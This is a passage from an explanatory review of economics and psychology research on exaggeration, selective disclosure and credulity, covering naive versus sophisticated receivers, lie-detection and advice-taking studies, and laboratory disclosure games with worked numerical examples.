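| 100% | £51 | £1 | £1 | 1 |
| 50% | £52 | £2 | £1 | 2 |
| 10% | £60 | £10 | £1 | 10 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the squared error averaged over all investors. This equals α × (b/α)², or b²/α.

The average error is £1 in every row, so it depends only on the analyst's bias. If a campaign taught most naive investors to discount his reports, and cut the naive share of investors from 50% to 10%, the market would remain as overvalued as before. The error of those who were still naive would rise from £2 to £10.

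The general version of the model allows for receivers who know that someone may be cheating them but don't work out by how much. If the naive investors in the table always subtract £5 from the analyst's claim, he can add another £5, leaving their error the same as before. A fixed discount protects them only if he doesn't know about it or can't raise his claim any further.

The same exaggeration makes sophisticated investors better informed than they would be without naive investors. When everyone is sophisticated, the analyst can credibly report only that the value lies in some interval. With even a few naive investors, a higher figure directly affects the average valuation. That gives him a reason not to overshoot, so sophisticated investors can trust the exact number after subtracting b/α.

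If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would gain nothing on average from its analysts' bias and would lose from their vagueness, so it would have its own reasons to separate research from investment banking. If it can exploit naive investors, it may prefer to keep them together. Kartik and colleagues conclude that requiring this separation, known as a Chinese wall, would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones.

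### What the result depends on

The formula b/α holds only if the scale has no upper limit. On a scale that ended at £100, an analyst who added £10 to everything would have to value a £95 share at £105. Senders near the top would have to bunch together, as they do in Kartik's model of lying costs. This matters most when naive receivers are rare. On an unbounded scale, their error grows indefinitely as α approaches zero, but on a bounded one it can't exceed the length of the scale, so the whole audience's mean squared error due to naivety shrinks to zero as α does. The economist Ying Chen studied a bounded version in which some senders are also honest. Kartik and colleagues report that her equilibrium approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model as the naive players disappear. The last row of the table therefore describes share prices better than star ratings.

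The sender must also know α, and sophisticated receivers must know what he believes about it. If the analyst thinks 10% of investors are naive when 50% are, he adds £10 and raises the average valuation by £5. If he thinks 50% are naive when only 10% are, he adds £2 and raises it by 20p. In general, the average error is b times the true naive share, divided by the share he assumes.

The third condition is that he cares about the average. Suppose that he advises a single client, who is naive with probability α. In the version that Kartik and colleagues solve, his report is still x + b/α, but now he can't get what he wants. With α at 10%, a sophisticated client values the £50 share at £50, which is £1 too low for him, and a naive one values it at £60, which is £9 too high. If his loss is the square of the gap, the expected loss is

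b² × (1/α − 1)

which is 9 here, against 1 if he could commit to telling the truth and every client believed him. He still doesn't report a lower figure, because a sophisticated client would then think the share was worth less than £50. What he gains from restraint with the naive client he would lose with the sophisticated one.

The sender will exaggerate even to a client who isn't naive if he thinks she might be. If she knows this, she discounts his message correctly and he doesn't deceive her.

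Exaggeration can also occur when everyone knows that the receiver is sophisticated, if lying reduces the sender's payoff. Suppose that the sender loses k × (m − x)² by reporting m when the truth is x. Well above the bottom of the scale, he exaggerates by about b/k, because beyond that point he would lose more from exaggerating further than he would gain from raising the receiver's belief. The receiver subtracts this exaggeration and recovers x exactly. With b at £1, k = 0.5 produces the same £2 of exaggeration as a naive share of 50%, but nobody ends up with a false belief. An inflated message is therefore weak evidence of deception, and a researcher has to look at how receivers respond to it to tell the two cases apart.

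### Silence with a naive audience

A sender who can't lie can exploit naive receivers only by withholding information. In the disclosure game with numbers from 1 to 5, unraveling begins because receivers treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose instead that when the sender is silent, a fraction α of receivers infers nothing and guesses 3, while the rest correctly guess the average of the numbers that silent senders hold. The sender wants the highest average guess. The figures that follow come from combining this game with the mixed audience that Kartik and colleagues use, not from a published study.

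Senders with a 4 or a 5 disclose, as before. So do senders with a 3, because some receivers guess less than 3 after silence. That leaves the 1s and 2s. If both stay silent, sophisticated receivers guess 1.5 and the average guess is

3α + 1.5(1 − α) = 1.5 + 1.5α

A sender with a 2 does better by showing his number if staying silent would get him less than 2, which happens when α is below one-third. Unraveling then goes as far as it would if all receivers were rational. Only a sender with a 1 stays silent, and sophisticated receivers infer from his silence that he has a 1.

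With a naive share of 60%, the average guess after silence is 2.4, so a sender with a 2 prefers to stay silent. The silent senders' true average is 1.5. Naive receivers overestimate a 1 by two points and a 2 by one. Sophisticated receivers are right on average, but they can no longer tell a 1 from a 2.

Up to the threshold, credulity harms only naive receivers, and they are wrong only about senders with a 1. Above it, sophisticated receivers lose information too, because naive receivers give senders who would otherwise have disclosed a reason to stay silent. In the analyst's market, naive investors had the opposite effect on sophisticated ones.

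The threshold depends partly on what people expect. If sophisticated receivers already take silence to mean a 1, the average guess after silence is 1 + 2α, and a sender with a 2 keeps disclosing until α reaches one-half. When α is between one-third and one-half, either outcome can persist, so disclosure can survive more naivety if the audience already expects it.

Cursed receivers produce the same average guess. If every receiver has a χ of 0.6 and reads disclosed numbers correctly, each guesses 2.4 when senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Researchers who recorded only the average guess couldn't tell whether everyone was somewhat naive or 60% were completely naive. But the mean squared error over the silent senders is about 1.1 when everyone is equally cursed and 1.6 when 60% are completely naive.

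Eyster and Rabin apply their model to politicians who can reveal or conceal their past indiscretions and future plans. Cursed voters think that even good candidates might keep quiet, so a candidate with a mildly embarrassing record can safely say nothing. Eyster and Rabin report that data from a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey support this prediction.

### When naivety helps the receiver

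A receiver who infers too little sometimes ends up closer to the truth. Suppose good and bad companies are equally common, and an independent audit costs a good company 4 and a bad one 8, because a bad one has more to clean up first. A company gains 10 if investors are certain it is good rather than certain it is bad. With rational investors, an audit can't fully separate good companies from bad ones, because a bad company would pay 8 to gain 10.

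If investors have a χ of 0.3, they put the chance that a company is good at 85% after an audit and 15% without one. The audit is now worth only 7, so good companies pay for it and bad ones don't. Investors therefore always judge correctly which companies are more likely to be good, though with less confidence than they should have. With a χ of 0.7, the audit is worth 3 and no company buys one. These figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern Eyster and Rabin describe, in which a little neglect can make a signal more informative and complete neglect always destroys it.

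Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, found a similar benefit in the setting where the sender commits to a reporting rule. A company wants to build a factory only if it will be profitable, and it hires a consultant who cares only about whether the factory is sustainable. Sustainable projects are somewhat more likely to be profitable:

| | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
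| Unsustainable | 25% | 10% |
| Sustainable | 35% | 30% |

A rational company makes the right decision 60% of the time, which is no better than if it had never hired her. She recommends every sustainable project, including those that lose money, and just enough profitable but unsustainable ones to make her advice worth following.

A naive company treats the two qualities as unrelated. It puts the chance that a project is both sustainable and profitable at 26% instead of 30%, so it is harder to convince. To persuade it, the consultant has to recommend 93% of the unsustainable but profitable projects, up from 50%, and the company's decisions are right 64% of the time. With other starting probabilities, the same naivety would make the company worse off. It benefits from the mistake only when it underestimates how often its interests and the consultant's coincide.

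This company understands the consultant's reporting rule perfectly but is mistaken about the world, and that mistake happens to make it more demanding. A receiver who takes claims at face value is instead mistaken about the sender, who can adjust his message to exploit her mistake.

### The same speaker, two audiences

*Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) compares naive and Bayesian listeners in a model of how opinions spread. Each person holds an opinion between −1 and 1 and wants others to adopt it. Listeners also give weight to their own views and to other speakers, so a speaker has to overstate his opinion to bring them all the way to it. The less weight they give his message, the more he exaggerates. If each listener gives it a weight of one-quarter, he wants them to think his opinion is four times as strong as it is.

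A speaker facing naive listeners simply exaggerates. If his opinion is 0.1, he claims 0.4, and if it is 0.25 or above, he claims 1, the maximum. Bayesian listeners know that he has a reason to exaggerate, so he can't credibly report an exact opinion to them. In the simplest informative equilibrium, he says only which side he is on, and they estimate his opinion as 0.5 or −0.5. He could use more than two messages, but the extra ones would distinguish only between speakers close to neutral. On each side, all speakers more than about 0.07 from neutral would still send the same message.

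If opinions are spread evenly, speakers on the positive side average 0.5, which is what Bayesian listeners believe. The model's formulas imply that naive listeners put the average at about 0.88. Their mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the Bayesians, so in this case listeners learn more from a coarse message they understand than from a detailed one they misread. Naive listeners make the opposite mistake about speakers on the negative side, so their errors cancel out over all speakers, and a test based only on the overall average would not detect them.

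Bayesian listeners avoid systematic error in this model because they know what the speaker is trying to do. A receiver who is careful only about evidence may still be misled. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who can't falsify data but chooses which variables to reveal. A naive receiver accepts any causal story that fits the data, so the sender can always persuade her that one of two correlated variables causes the other. A sophisticated receiver accepts a story only if the data rule out every rival, and the sender can never convince her that the true direction of causation is reversed.

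A sender can still mislead a receiver who checks his story against accurate data. Suppose an MBA has no effect on earnings, but able and sociable people are more likely both to get one and to earn more. A business school tells an employee about only one variable besides MBAs and earnings, job experience. In the data, experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same earnings. The only causal story about these three variables that fits the data is that experience and an MBA both raise earnings. The employee reaches this false conclusion because she considers only the variables she was shown.

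Her employer, who would rather not pay for the degree, will find it harder to change her mind. If he tells her about ability, she sees that MBAs and earnings are still correlated among equally able people, so she still believes that the degree helps. The school needed only one well-chosen variable to create the link, but he has to reveal every common cause of MBAs and earnings to remove it.

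## The argument that people trust for good reason, or too little

Models of credulity show how a sender can exploit receivers who believe what he says, but not how many such receivers there are. Many psychologists and communication researchers think that credulity does people little harm, though they disagree about why. Some argue that people check what they hear well enough to reject most harmful messages. Others argue that people hardly check at all and are usually right not to, because most of what they hear is true. Experiments on advice and news even suggest that people often trust too little.

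### Checking what others say

Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which lets others mislead them. If listening had done people more harm than good, evolution should have favoured those who ignored what they heard, and speakers would then have had no reason to talk. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk.

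The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of those researchers, has since developed the argument. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he concludes from the experimental evidence that people compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given for it, and place more trust in speakers who seem competent and well-meaning.

These checks help a receiver guess the speaker's strategy. But she can know that an analyst has a reason to exaggerate without knowing by how much, so even a vigilant receiver may discount the message too much or too little.

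In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extends the argument to mass persuasion. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, he argues that virtually all attempts at it fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. A review in the online magazine UnHerd reports his replies to two obvious counterexamples: Nazi propaganda didn't win over most people, and even outspoken flat-earthers keep their belief separate from the rest of their lives. A belief that hardly affects what people do does them little harm, so they have less reason to check it.

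Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than many suppose, but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument leaves room for this doubt because it requires only that listening benefits people on average over all speakers. Some speakers could still regularly harm those who listen to them. Persuasion that fails with almost everyone can also be worthwhile for the sender. A fraudster who emails a million people and fools one in 10,000 has 100 victims.

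### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people check much less than this. In his truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion, and they usually don't consider that it might be a lie. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives an example from psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

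Levine once saw this readiness to believe as lazy thinking, but came to regard it as useful. Communication would hardly function if people questioned every statement, and most people are honest most of the time. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, a review of the evidence, reports that most people in the United States, Japan and South Korea are honest, while a few lie far more than average.

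People who do try to spot lies are bad at it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without aids such as a polygraph. The messages typically lasted just under a minute. People judged them correctly 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 61% of the true messages but identified only 48% of the lies. Paying people to spot lies doesn't seem to help much. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and viewers paid to tell them apart still did little better than chance.

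In most of the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, exactly half of the messages were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from the standpoint of truth-default theory and considers what this even split implies. A simple calculation shows why it matters. If people accept 61% of truths and catch 48% of lies whatever the mix, their accuracy is

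0.61 × share of honest messages + 0.48 × share of lies

The table compares this with believing everything and believing nothing:

| Honest messages | Believe everything | Judge each message | Believe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Judging each message is the best of the three policies only when between about 46% and 55% of messages are honest. The experiments fall within that narrow range. Levine argues that people do better outside the laboratory because they can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know.

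The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a person gains £1 by acting on a true message and loses £9 by acting on a false one, believing messages leaves them better off on average only when more than 90% are true. Levine accepts this and recommends trust where most messages are honest and a lie would do little harm.

A sender with a standing motive to mislead creates a different problem, because his messages can be unreliable even when most messages are true. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 claims. People with no reason to mislead her make 900 of them, and 99% of those are true. The other 100 come from sellers who call their product good whatever its quality, and only 40 of the products are good. If she believes everything, she is right 931 times out of 1,000, but 60 of her 69 mistakes are about the sellers' products, and all 60 favour the seller.

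To decide whether to believe a seller, she therefore needs to know what share of sellers' claims are true, not what share of all messages are honest. Her experience with the other 900 claims may even hurt her if it leaves her in the habit of believing.

### Giving advice too little weight

Research on advice finds an error in the other direction. In a standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

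weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. If the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, she should move halfway toward the advice.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. They argue that advice gets less weight because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. In a follow-up, *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and showed them guesses drawn at random from 50 other students' answers. A bonus for accurate final answers gave them a reason to use the advice well. The average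 weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than one-half.

One question was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who guesses 1905, sees a guess of 1830 and moves 27% of the way toward it ends up at 1885. Moving halfway would have taken her to 1867 or 1868, closer to the correct answer of 1869.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards advisers who seemed good. They do respond to quality, but the right response depends on how accurate the adviser is. If neither party is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight is

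s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a is that of the adviser's. A weight of 32% is right for an adviser whose errors are about one and a half times as large as hers, which is plausible for a poor one. A weight of 48% treats a good adviser as slightly worse than herself. If his errors are really half the size of hers, she should move 80% of the way.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's use of advice fell short of a Bayesian benchmark. In the experiment, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial agents that differed in accuracy and confidence. Participants adapted to each agent but still relied too much on themselves, especially when the agent was good. Telling them how accurate they and the agent were didn't remove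 the error, so not knowing those accuracies can't fully explain it.

The average weight people give to advice can hide large differences between them. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the researchers Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that a typical average of 0.3 may come from a mixture of strategies. If three in ten people adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, the average suggests an audience that is hard to persuade, but the sender faces a naive share of 30%.

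We can learn little about bias from these experiments, because the advisers usually have nothing to gain. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most of them don't study advice in the strict sense of an opinion that someone gives in order to help. The experiments show that people undervalue a stranger's honest guess, but people may treat a salesman's recommendation differently.

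### Doubting true news

News is closer to the problem of biased senders, because some of its producers want to mislead. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news items. Fact-checkers had identified most of the false ones. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

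On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so people underrated true news by 0.40 on average and overrated false news by 0.36. Pfänder and Altay argue that doubting true stories may do more damage than believing false ones, because most of the news that people see is true. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, for example, the errors add up to 38 points on true stories and 1.8 on false ones.

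The finding depends partly on the set-up. If half the headlines in a test are true and people give their ratings as probabilities, a Bayesian's ratings will average 0.5, however poorly she tells true from false. The midpoint of the two averages above is very close to that, at 0.48. On this reading, people doubt true headlines mostly because they have difficulty telling them from false ones, and only slightly because they lean towards disbelief in general.

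The choice of headlines matters even more. Three of the articles, with 10,170 American participants, used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, instead of stories picked by fact-checkers. In those studies, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing the headlines. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than they are when scrolling through a news feed.

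People distinguished true stories from false ones about equally well whether or not a story suited their political side, but they were much more sceptical of stories that didn't. Their scepticism depended on whether they liked the message rather than on whether the sender had a reason to slant it, as it should, so it only resembles vigilance.

### Whether trust follows the sender's motive

A receiver can be too sceptical on average and still discount biased messages too little. Suppose an investor values two shares at £50 each. One analyst tells her, honestly and correctly, that the first is worth £60. Another tells her the second is also worth £60, having added £10 to its true value. If she moves 30% of the way towards each figure, she values both shares at £53. The dishonest analyst has made her overvalue the second share by £3, but she undervalues the first by £7. Her valuations are therefore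 £2 too low on average, which makes her look too sceptical.

He could try to raise it further by exaggerating more. But Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. This limits what exaggeration can achieve, but it also leads people to discount an honest analyst's surprising news.

To discount correctly, the investor would have to trust the second analyst less because of his motive. Asking whether people trust too much or too little overall can't show whether they adjust for motives in this way. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a paper on general trust, describes large replication studies in which more trusting people accepted more statements, true and false, but were no better or worse at telling which were true.

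Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, tested the question more directly. They told viewers that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers in a set of videos would be truthful. The figure influenced viewers' early impressions, but its effect faded as they watched. In their final judgments, viewers who expected mostly truths leaned towards belief, while those who expected mostly lies didn't lean towards disbelief.

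At the detection rates that Bond and DePaulo found, if only one speaker in five is honest, a statement that strikes a viewer as true has about a 23% chance of being true. Someone who accepted the 20% figure should therefore have called almost every statement a lie. Perhaps the viewers in Street and Richardson's study didn't because they doubted the figure, or thought that what they saw outweighed it. Levine similarly reports that in his own work, making people suspicious reduced their tendency to believe but never reversed it.

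Defenders of human judgement can reply that a percentage from an experimenter is an unnatural cue, and that people respond well to motives they can see. In truth-default theory, an apparent motive to lie is one trigger of suspicion, along with contradictions, conflicts with known facts and warnings from others. In experiments by Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair, people believed almost all confessions of wrongdoing but often doubted denials. This makes sense because guilty people have an obvious reason to deny what they did, while innocent people rarely have a reason to confess.

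Other signs of suspicion are less helpful. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people judged 57% of messages truthful when speakers had no special incentive to be believed, and 53% when they had one. Adjusting for other differences between the studies cuts this gap to under two percentage points. The gap also seems to reflect how speakers looked, since motivation lowered their credibility on video but not in audio recordings. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who are afraid of not being believed start to look like the popular image of a liar. If so, speakers' credibility depends partly on how nervous they look, whether or not they are lying.

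News readers know something about their senders too. Pfänder and Altay cite research in which the public's trust in different outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings. But in studies, showing the source of each story made no significant difference to how well people told true stories from false ones. A headline's content may already reveal most of what its source would add, or readers may not use what they know about the source.

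The evidence on confessions and denials shows that people can adjust their trust in the right direction, but not that they adjust it enough. If people believe 70% of denials and only half are true, they have noticed the motive to lie but allowed too little for it. To measure that shortfall, researchers need experiments in which they know how biased the sender is, including ones where the sender discloses a conflict of interest or is an AI system.

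## What people infer when a sender stays silent or vague

To measure whether people allow enough for a sender's bias, a researcher has to know what the sender wants and what he is hiding. In a laboratory disclosure game, she sets his incentives and records what he holds back. Jin and colleagues ran the game at Harvard Business School with numbers from 1 to 5. Their 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds, and a computer paired them anonymously in every round. If the sender did not report his number, the receiver saw a blank space and knew this was his choice. She could guess the number in steps of half a point.

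Both players' points depended on her guess:

receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

sender's points = 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

A receiver whose guess was off by one earned 20 fewer points than for a correct guess, and one whose guess was off by two earned 53 fewer. The sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 but lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. Participants read these payoffs from a table, so they didn't have to understand the formulas.

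A real business may have innocent reasons for silence, but this design removes most of them. Reporting is free, every sender knows his number, nobody can lie, and anonymous partners can't build a reputation. If unraveling still fails, the cause must be how people reason or what they care about besides points.

It did partly fail. Senders reported 11% of 1s, 44.5% of 2s, over 80% of 3s and over 90% of 4s and 5s. Receivers understood that silence was a bad sign, since they guessed well below the average of 3, but they still guessed too high. Some groups learned the outcome of each round and others didn't, and some people kept one role throughout while others switched:

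| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of 2s that senders reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Overestimate, rounds 1–15 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Overestimate, rounds 31–45 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

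These guesses should be judged against the average number that senders hid. In equilibrium, receivers should read silence as a 1, but senders hid many 2s and some 3s, so always guessing 1 would have been too pessimistic.

When senders stayed silent, receivers earned about 10% to 13% less than they would have with the best possible guess, and 21% to 26% less than in a game where every number was disclosed. By a rough calculation, somewhat more than half of the larger loss came from missing information, and the rest came from receivers' own guessing errors.

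### Ruling out carelessness and kindness

Jin and colleagues tested whether people were careless because so little money was at stake. A one-point mistake cost a receiver only about ten cents, so they had the participants with fixed roles play once more for ten times the money. Receivers still lost 9.3% of what they could have earned, against 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senders' losses fell from 5.5% to 3.4%, so the higher stakes made senders, but not receivers, more careful. The opponent in this extra round was a computer that copied a choice from an earlier round, so receivers can't have guessed high to do the sender a favour.

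Guesses about reported numbers offer another check, because receivers had nothing to infer, yet some still guessed wrong. From these mistakes, the researchers estimated that receivers guessed at random 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the group, and were deliberately generous about 4% of the time. When they applied these rates to silent senders, the predicted errors differed from the actual ones by 1.2 to 1.4 points on average. When they also allowed for naive beliefs, the difference fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 points.

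It is harder to estimate how naive the receivers were. They guessed in half-point steps, which means many different beliefs lead to the same best guess. On a scale where 100% means treating all five numbers as equally likely after silence, receivers without feedback could have been anywhere from about 3% or 4% naive to nearly 60%. With feedback, the range was 0.1% to 14%.

A simple calculation gives a single figure. Suppose that naive receivers guess 3 after silence and everyone else guesses the true average of the hidden numbers. The naive share is then

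α = (average guess − average hidden number) / (3 − average hidden number)

This comes to 40% in both groups without feedback and 16% in the group with it. These shares are somewhat too high if some guesses were random, since random guesses also average 3. A mixed audience fits the individual data better than one in which everybody is slightly naive, because most people were estimated to be either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all. In the model of silence before a mixed audience, when 40% of receivers are naive, a sender with a 2 may either disclose it or stay silent, depending on what sophisticated receivers expect. Senders in the experiment did both, reporting a little over 40% of their 2s.

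### Why shrewd senders make naive receivers

In two of the three groups, people switched between roles at random, and by the fifth round a participant had a 94% chance of having played both. Even so, they played the two roles with very different skill. After the last round, people who had been senders estimated the average guess that receivers made when a sender stayed silent. Their estimates averaged 2.27 and 2.14 in the groups without feedback, close to the true figures of 2.24 and 2.28. More than 85% of their decisions were consistent with their own estimates, in that they hid numbers below the estimate and showed numbers above it.

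People who had been receivers did worse when they estimated how often senders reported each number. They thought senders had reported 27% to 32% of their 2s, when the actual share was 42% to 50%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated how many silent senders had 2s and 3s, which made their guesses about the unreported numbers too high.

The receiver's task is harder than the sender's. A sender holding a 2 only has to estimate what the receiver will guess if he stays silent, then compare that guess with his number. A receiver who sees a blank has to imagine a sender with each of the five numbers, judge how likely each is to stay silent, and combine the answers. Jin and colleagues cite voting research showing that people find this kind of hypothetical thinking hard.

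If receivers guessed badly only because they didn't know what senders did, telling them should have helped. After round 45, the researchers showed everyone in the two groups with changing roles how often the senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. Over the next five rounds, guesses after silence didn't fall significantly in either group, and if anything they rose. The equilibrium view assumes that receivers know the sender's strategy, but these receivers didn't use it even when it was on the screen.

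### Learning from one's own mistakes

Seeing the hidden number after each guess did help. Receivers who saw that they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender stayed silent, and by the last 15 rounds their average overestimate was only 0.03. Receivers then guessed about 1.5 after silence, so a sender with a 2 did worse by hiding it. The group that also switched roles but got no feedback still overestimated by 0.42, so practice in both roles can't explain the improvement.

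This supports the claim that experience corrects naive receivers, but under conditions that made learning easy. People faced the same question repeatedly and got a clear answer within seconds each time. Someone who buys a house or a car gets few chances to learn. The lesson also doesn't transfer easily. In an experiment by Ying Xue Li and Burkhard Schipper, described by Jin and colleagues, people who had learned to play with one range of numbers had trouble applying what they had learned to another.

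### Saying "top ten" instead of "tenth"

Many senders can be vague instead of telling all or saying nothing. A college that ranks tenth may call itself a top-ten college, and a winemaker whose grapes don't come from Bordeaux may put only "France" on the label. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studied such vague claims with 158 people in Munich, who played 15 rounds with numbers from 0 to 5 and learned the result after each. Half of the senders had to either report their exact number or say nothing. The other half could report any range that contained their number, so a sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5".

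Milgrom's sceptical buyer would read "2 to 5" as 2, while a naive receiver would guess 3.5, the middle of the range. If senders know that some receivers are naive, their best policy is to give a range that starts at the true number and runs to the top of the scale. Most senders came close to this. The main exception was senders with a 1, who more often said nothing.

The researchers measured how far up the stated range each guess lay, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so that they could compare guesses after different messages. Guesses clustered at 0 and 0.5, as the theory predicts for sceptical and naive receivers respectively. The guesses averaged 0.25, while the true numbers averaged 0.13. The researchers classed 43% of receivers across both halves of the experiment as naive, but their threshold was low. They counted anyone who gave the fully naive answer in at least 15% of the rounds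 in which the sender hadn't revealed his exact number.

A rule that forces senders to be exact or silent has opposite effects on the two kinds of receiver. Sophisticated receivers can decode a range perfectly, but when senders can't use ranges, more of them say nothing, and silence mixes different numbers together. Naive receivers gain because silence misleads them about only a few low numbers, whereas ranges mislead them about every number except the highest. With a naive share of 43%, the theory predicts these average errors:

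| | Ranges allowed | Exact number or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive receivers | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Sophisticated receivers | 0 | 0.17 |
| All receivers | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Deversi and colleagues prove that in their model the exact rule gives the lower overall error for any share of naive receivers. If nearly all receivers are sophisticated, all senders except those with a 0 disclose under the exact rule, so the rule doesn't hurt sophisticated receivers.

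In the experiment, the exact rule reduced naive receivers' average error by a quarter of a point. Sophisticated receivers' error rose by 0.14 and overall error fell by 0.06, but both changes could have been chance. The overall improvement grew to a statistically significant 0.16 when the researchers kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as the theory predicts. They chose this restriction after seeing that a few senders with a 5 had oddly stayed silent, so the 0.16 improvement is weaker evidence than the result for naive receivers.

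Receivers became more sceptical with experience. Under the exact rule, senders reported 21% of their 2s in the first five rounds and 67% in the last five. But receivers still overestimated significantly at the end, whether or not senders could use ranges.

### Working out who has something to hide

In all these games, every sender wants the receiver to guess as high as possible, so the receiver always knows which way the sender would want to mislead them. Motives are often less obvious. A company that plans to enter a rival's market wants the rival to think it will stay out, but one that plans to stay out may want the rival to expect it, so that the rival wastes money preparing.

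*Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) gave senders a variety of such motives. In 3,690 games, played mostly by French science students, the sender saw two cards, each yellow or blue, and could show the receiver both, one or neither. The receiver earned three points for choosing the action that matched the combination of colors, and nothing otherwise. She could see how much the sender would earn from each of her actions, and learned the outcome after every round.

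In the simplest games, only one of the three combinations gave the sender a reason to hide his cards. Receivers who saw no cards chose correctly 94% of the time, so people can interpret silence very well when only one combination would explain it. In other games, two combinations gave the sender a reason to hide, and accuracy after silence fell to 50%. Receivers still chose the most sceptical interpretation 68% of the time, but it was often wrong because senders with either combination stayed silent. The numbers game presents the same difficulty when senders with a 2 stay silent along with those with a 1.

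One game shows that disclosure can also fail for reasons other than naivety. A sender with two yellow cards wanted the receiver to think he had two blue ones, and a sender with two blue cards wanted her to think he had two yellow ones. A sender with one of each was happy for her to know the truth. The game has an equilibrium in which the receiver can work out every sender's cards, but it requires her to assume that a silent sender has one of each. The other two types of sender would then gain nothing by staying silent.

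Receivers did this only 8% of the time. That was a sensible response to what senders did, although it would look like a failure of scepticism if compared only with the equilibrium. Senders who were happy with the truth nearly always showed both cards, so a silent sender almost certainly had two cards of the same colour. A receiver who worked this out could still only guess between two yellows and two blues, and would be right about half the time. The actual figure was 51%.

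### When scepticism brings bad news

Receivers may also prefer some conclusions to others. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) had people in Berlin take a short intelligence test and then play ten games without feedback. In some sessions, the hidden number was the receiver's own rank on the test, from first to fifth, against four earlier test-takers. In others, it was a rank based on random numbers that meant nothing to her. The sender always saw only a "secret number", so he had no reason to be tactful.

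The researchers also varied what the sender wanted. Suppose he earns more when the receiver guesses that her rank is near first, and he tells her it is "first to third". The sceptical reading is third, the worst rank in that range, which is unwelcome if the rank measures her intelligence. If he earns more when she guesses near fifth, he might say "third to fifth". The sceptical reading is still third, but it is now the most flattering rank in the range.

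On a scale where 1 is fully sceptical and 0 is the opposite end of the stated range, scepticism averaged:

| | Rank with no meaning | Rank on the intelligence test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender wants a guess near first | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Sender wants a guess near fifth | 0.64 | 0.69 |

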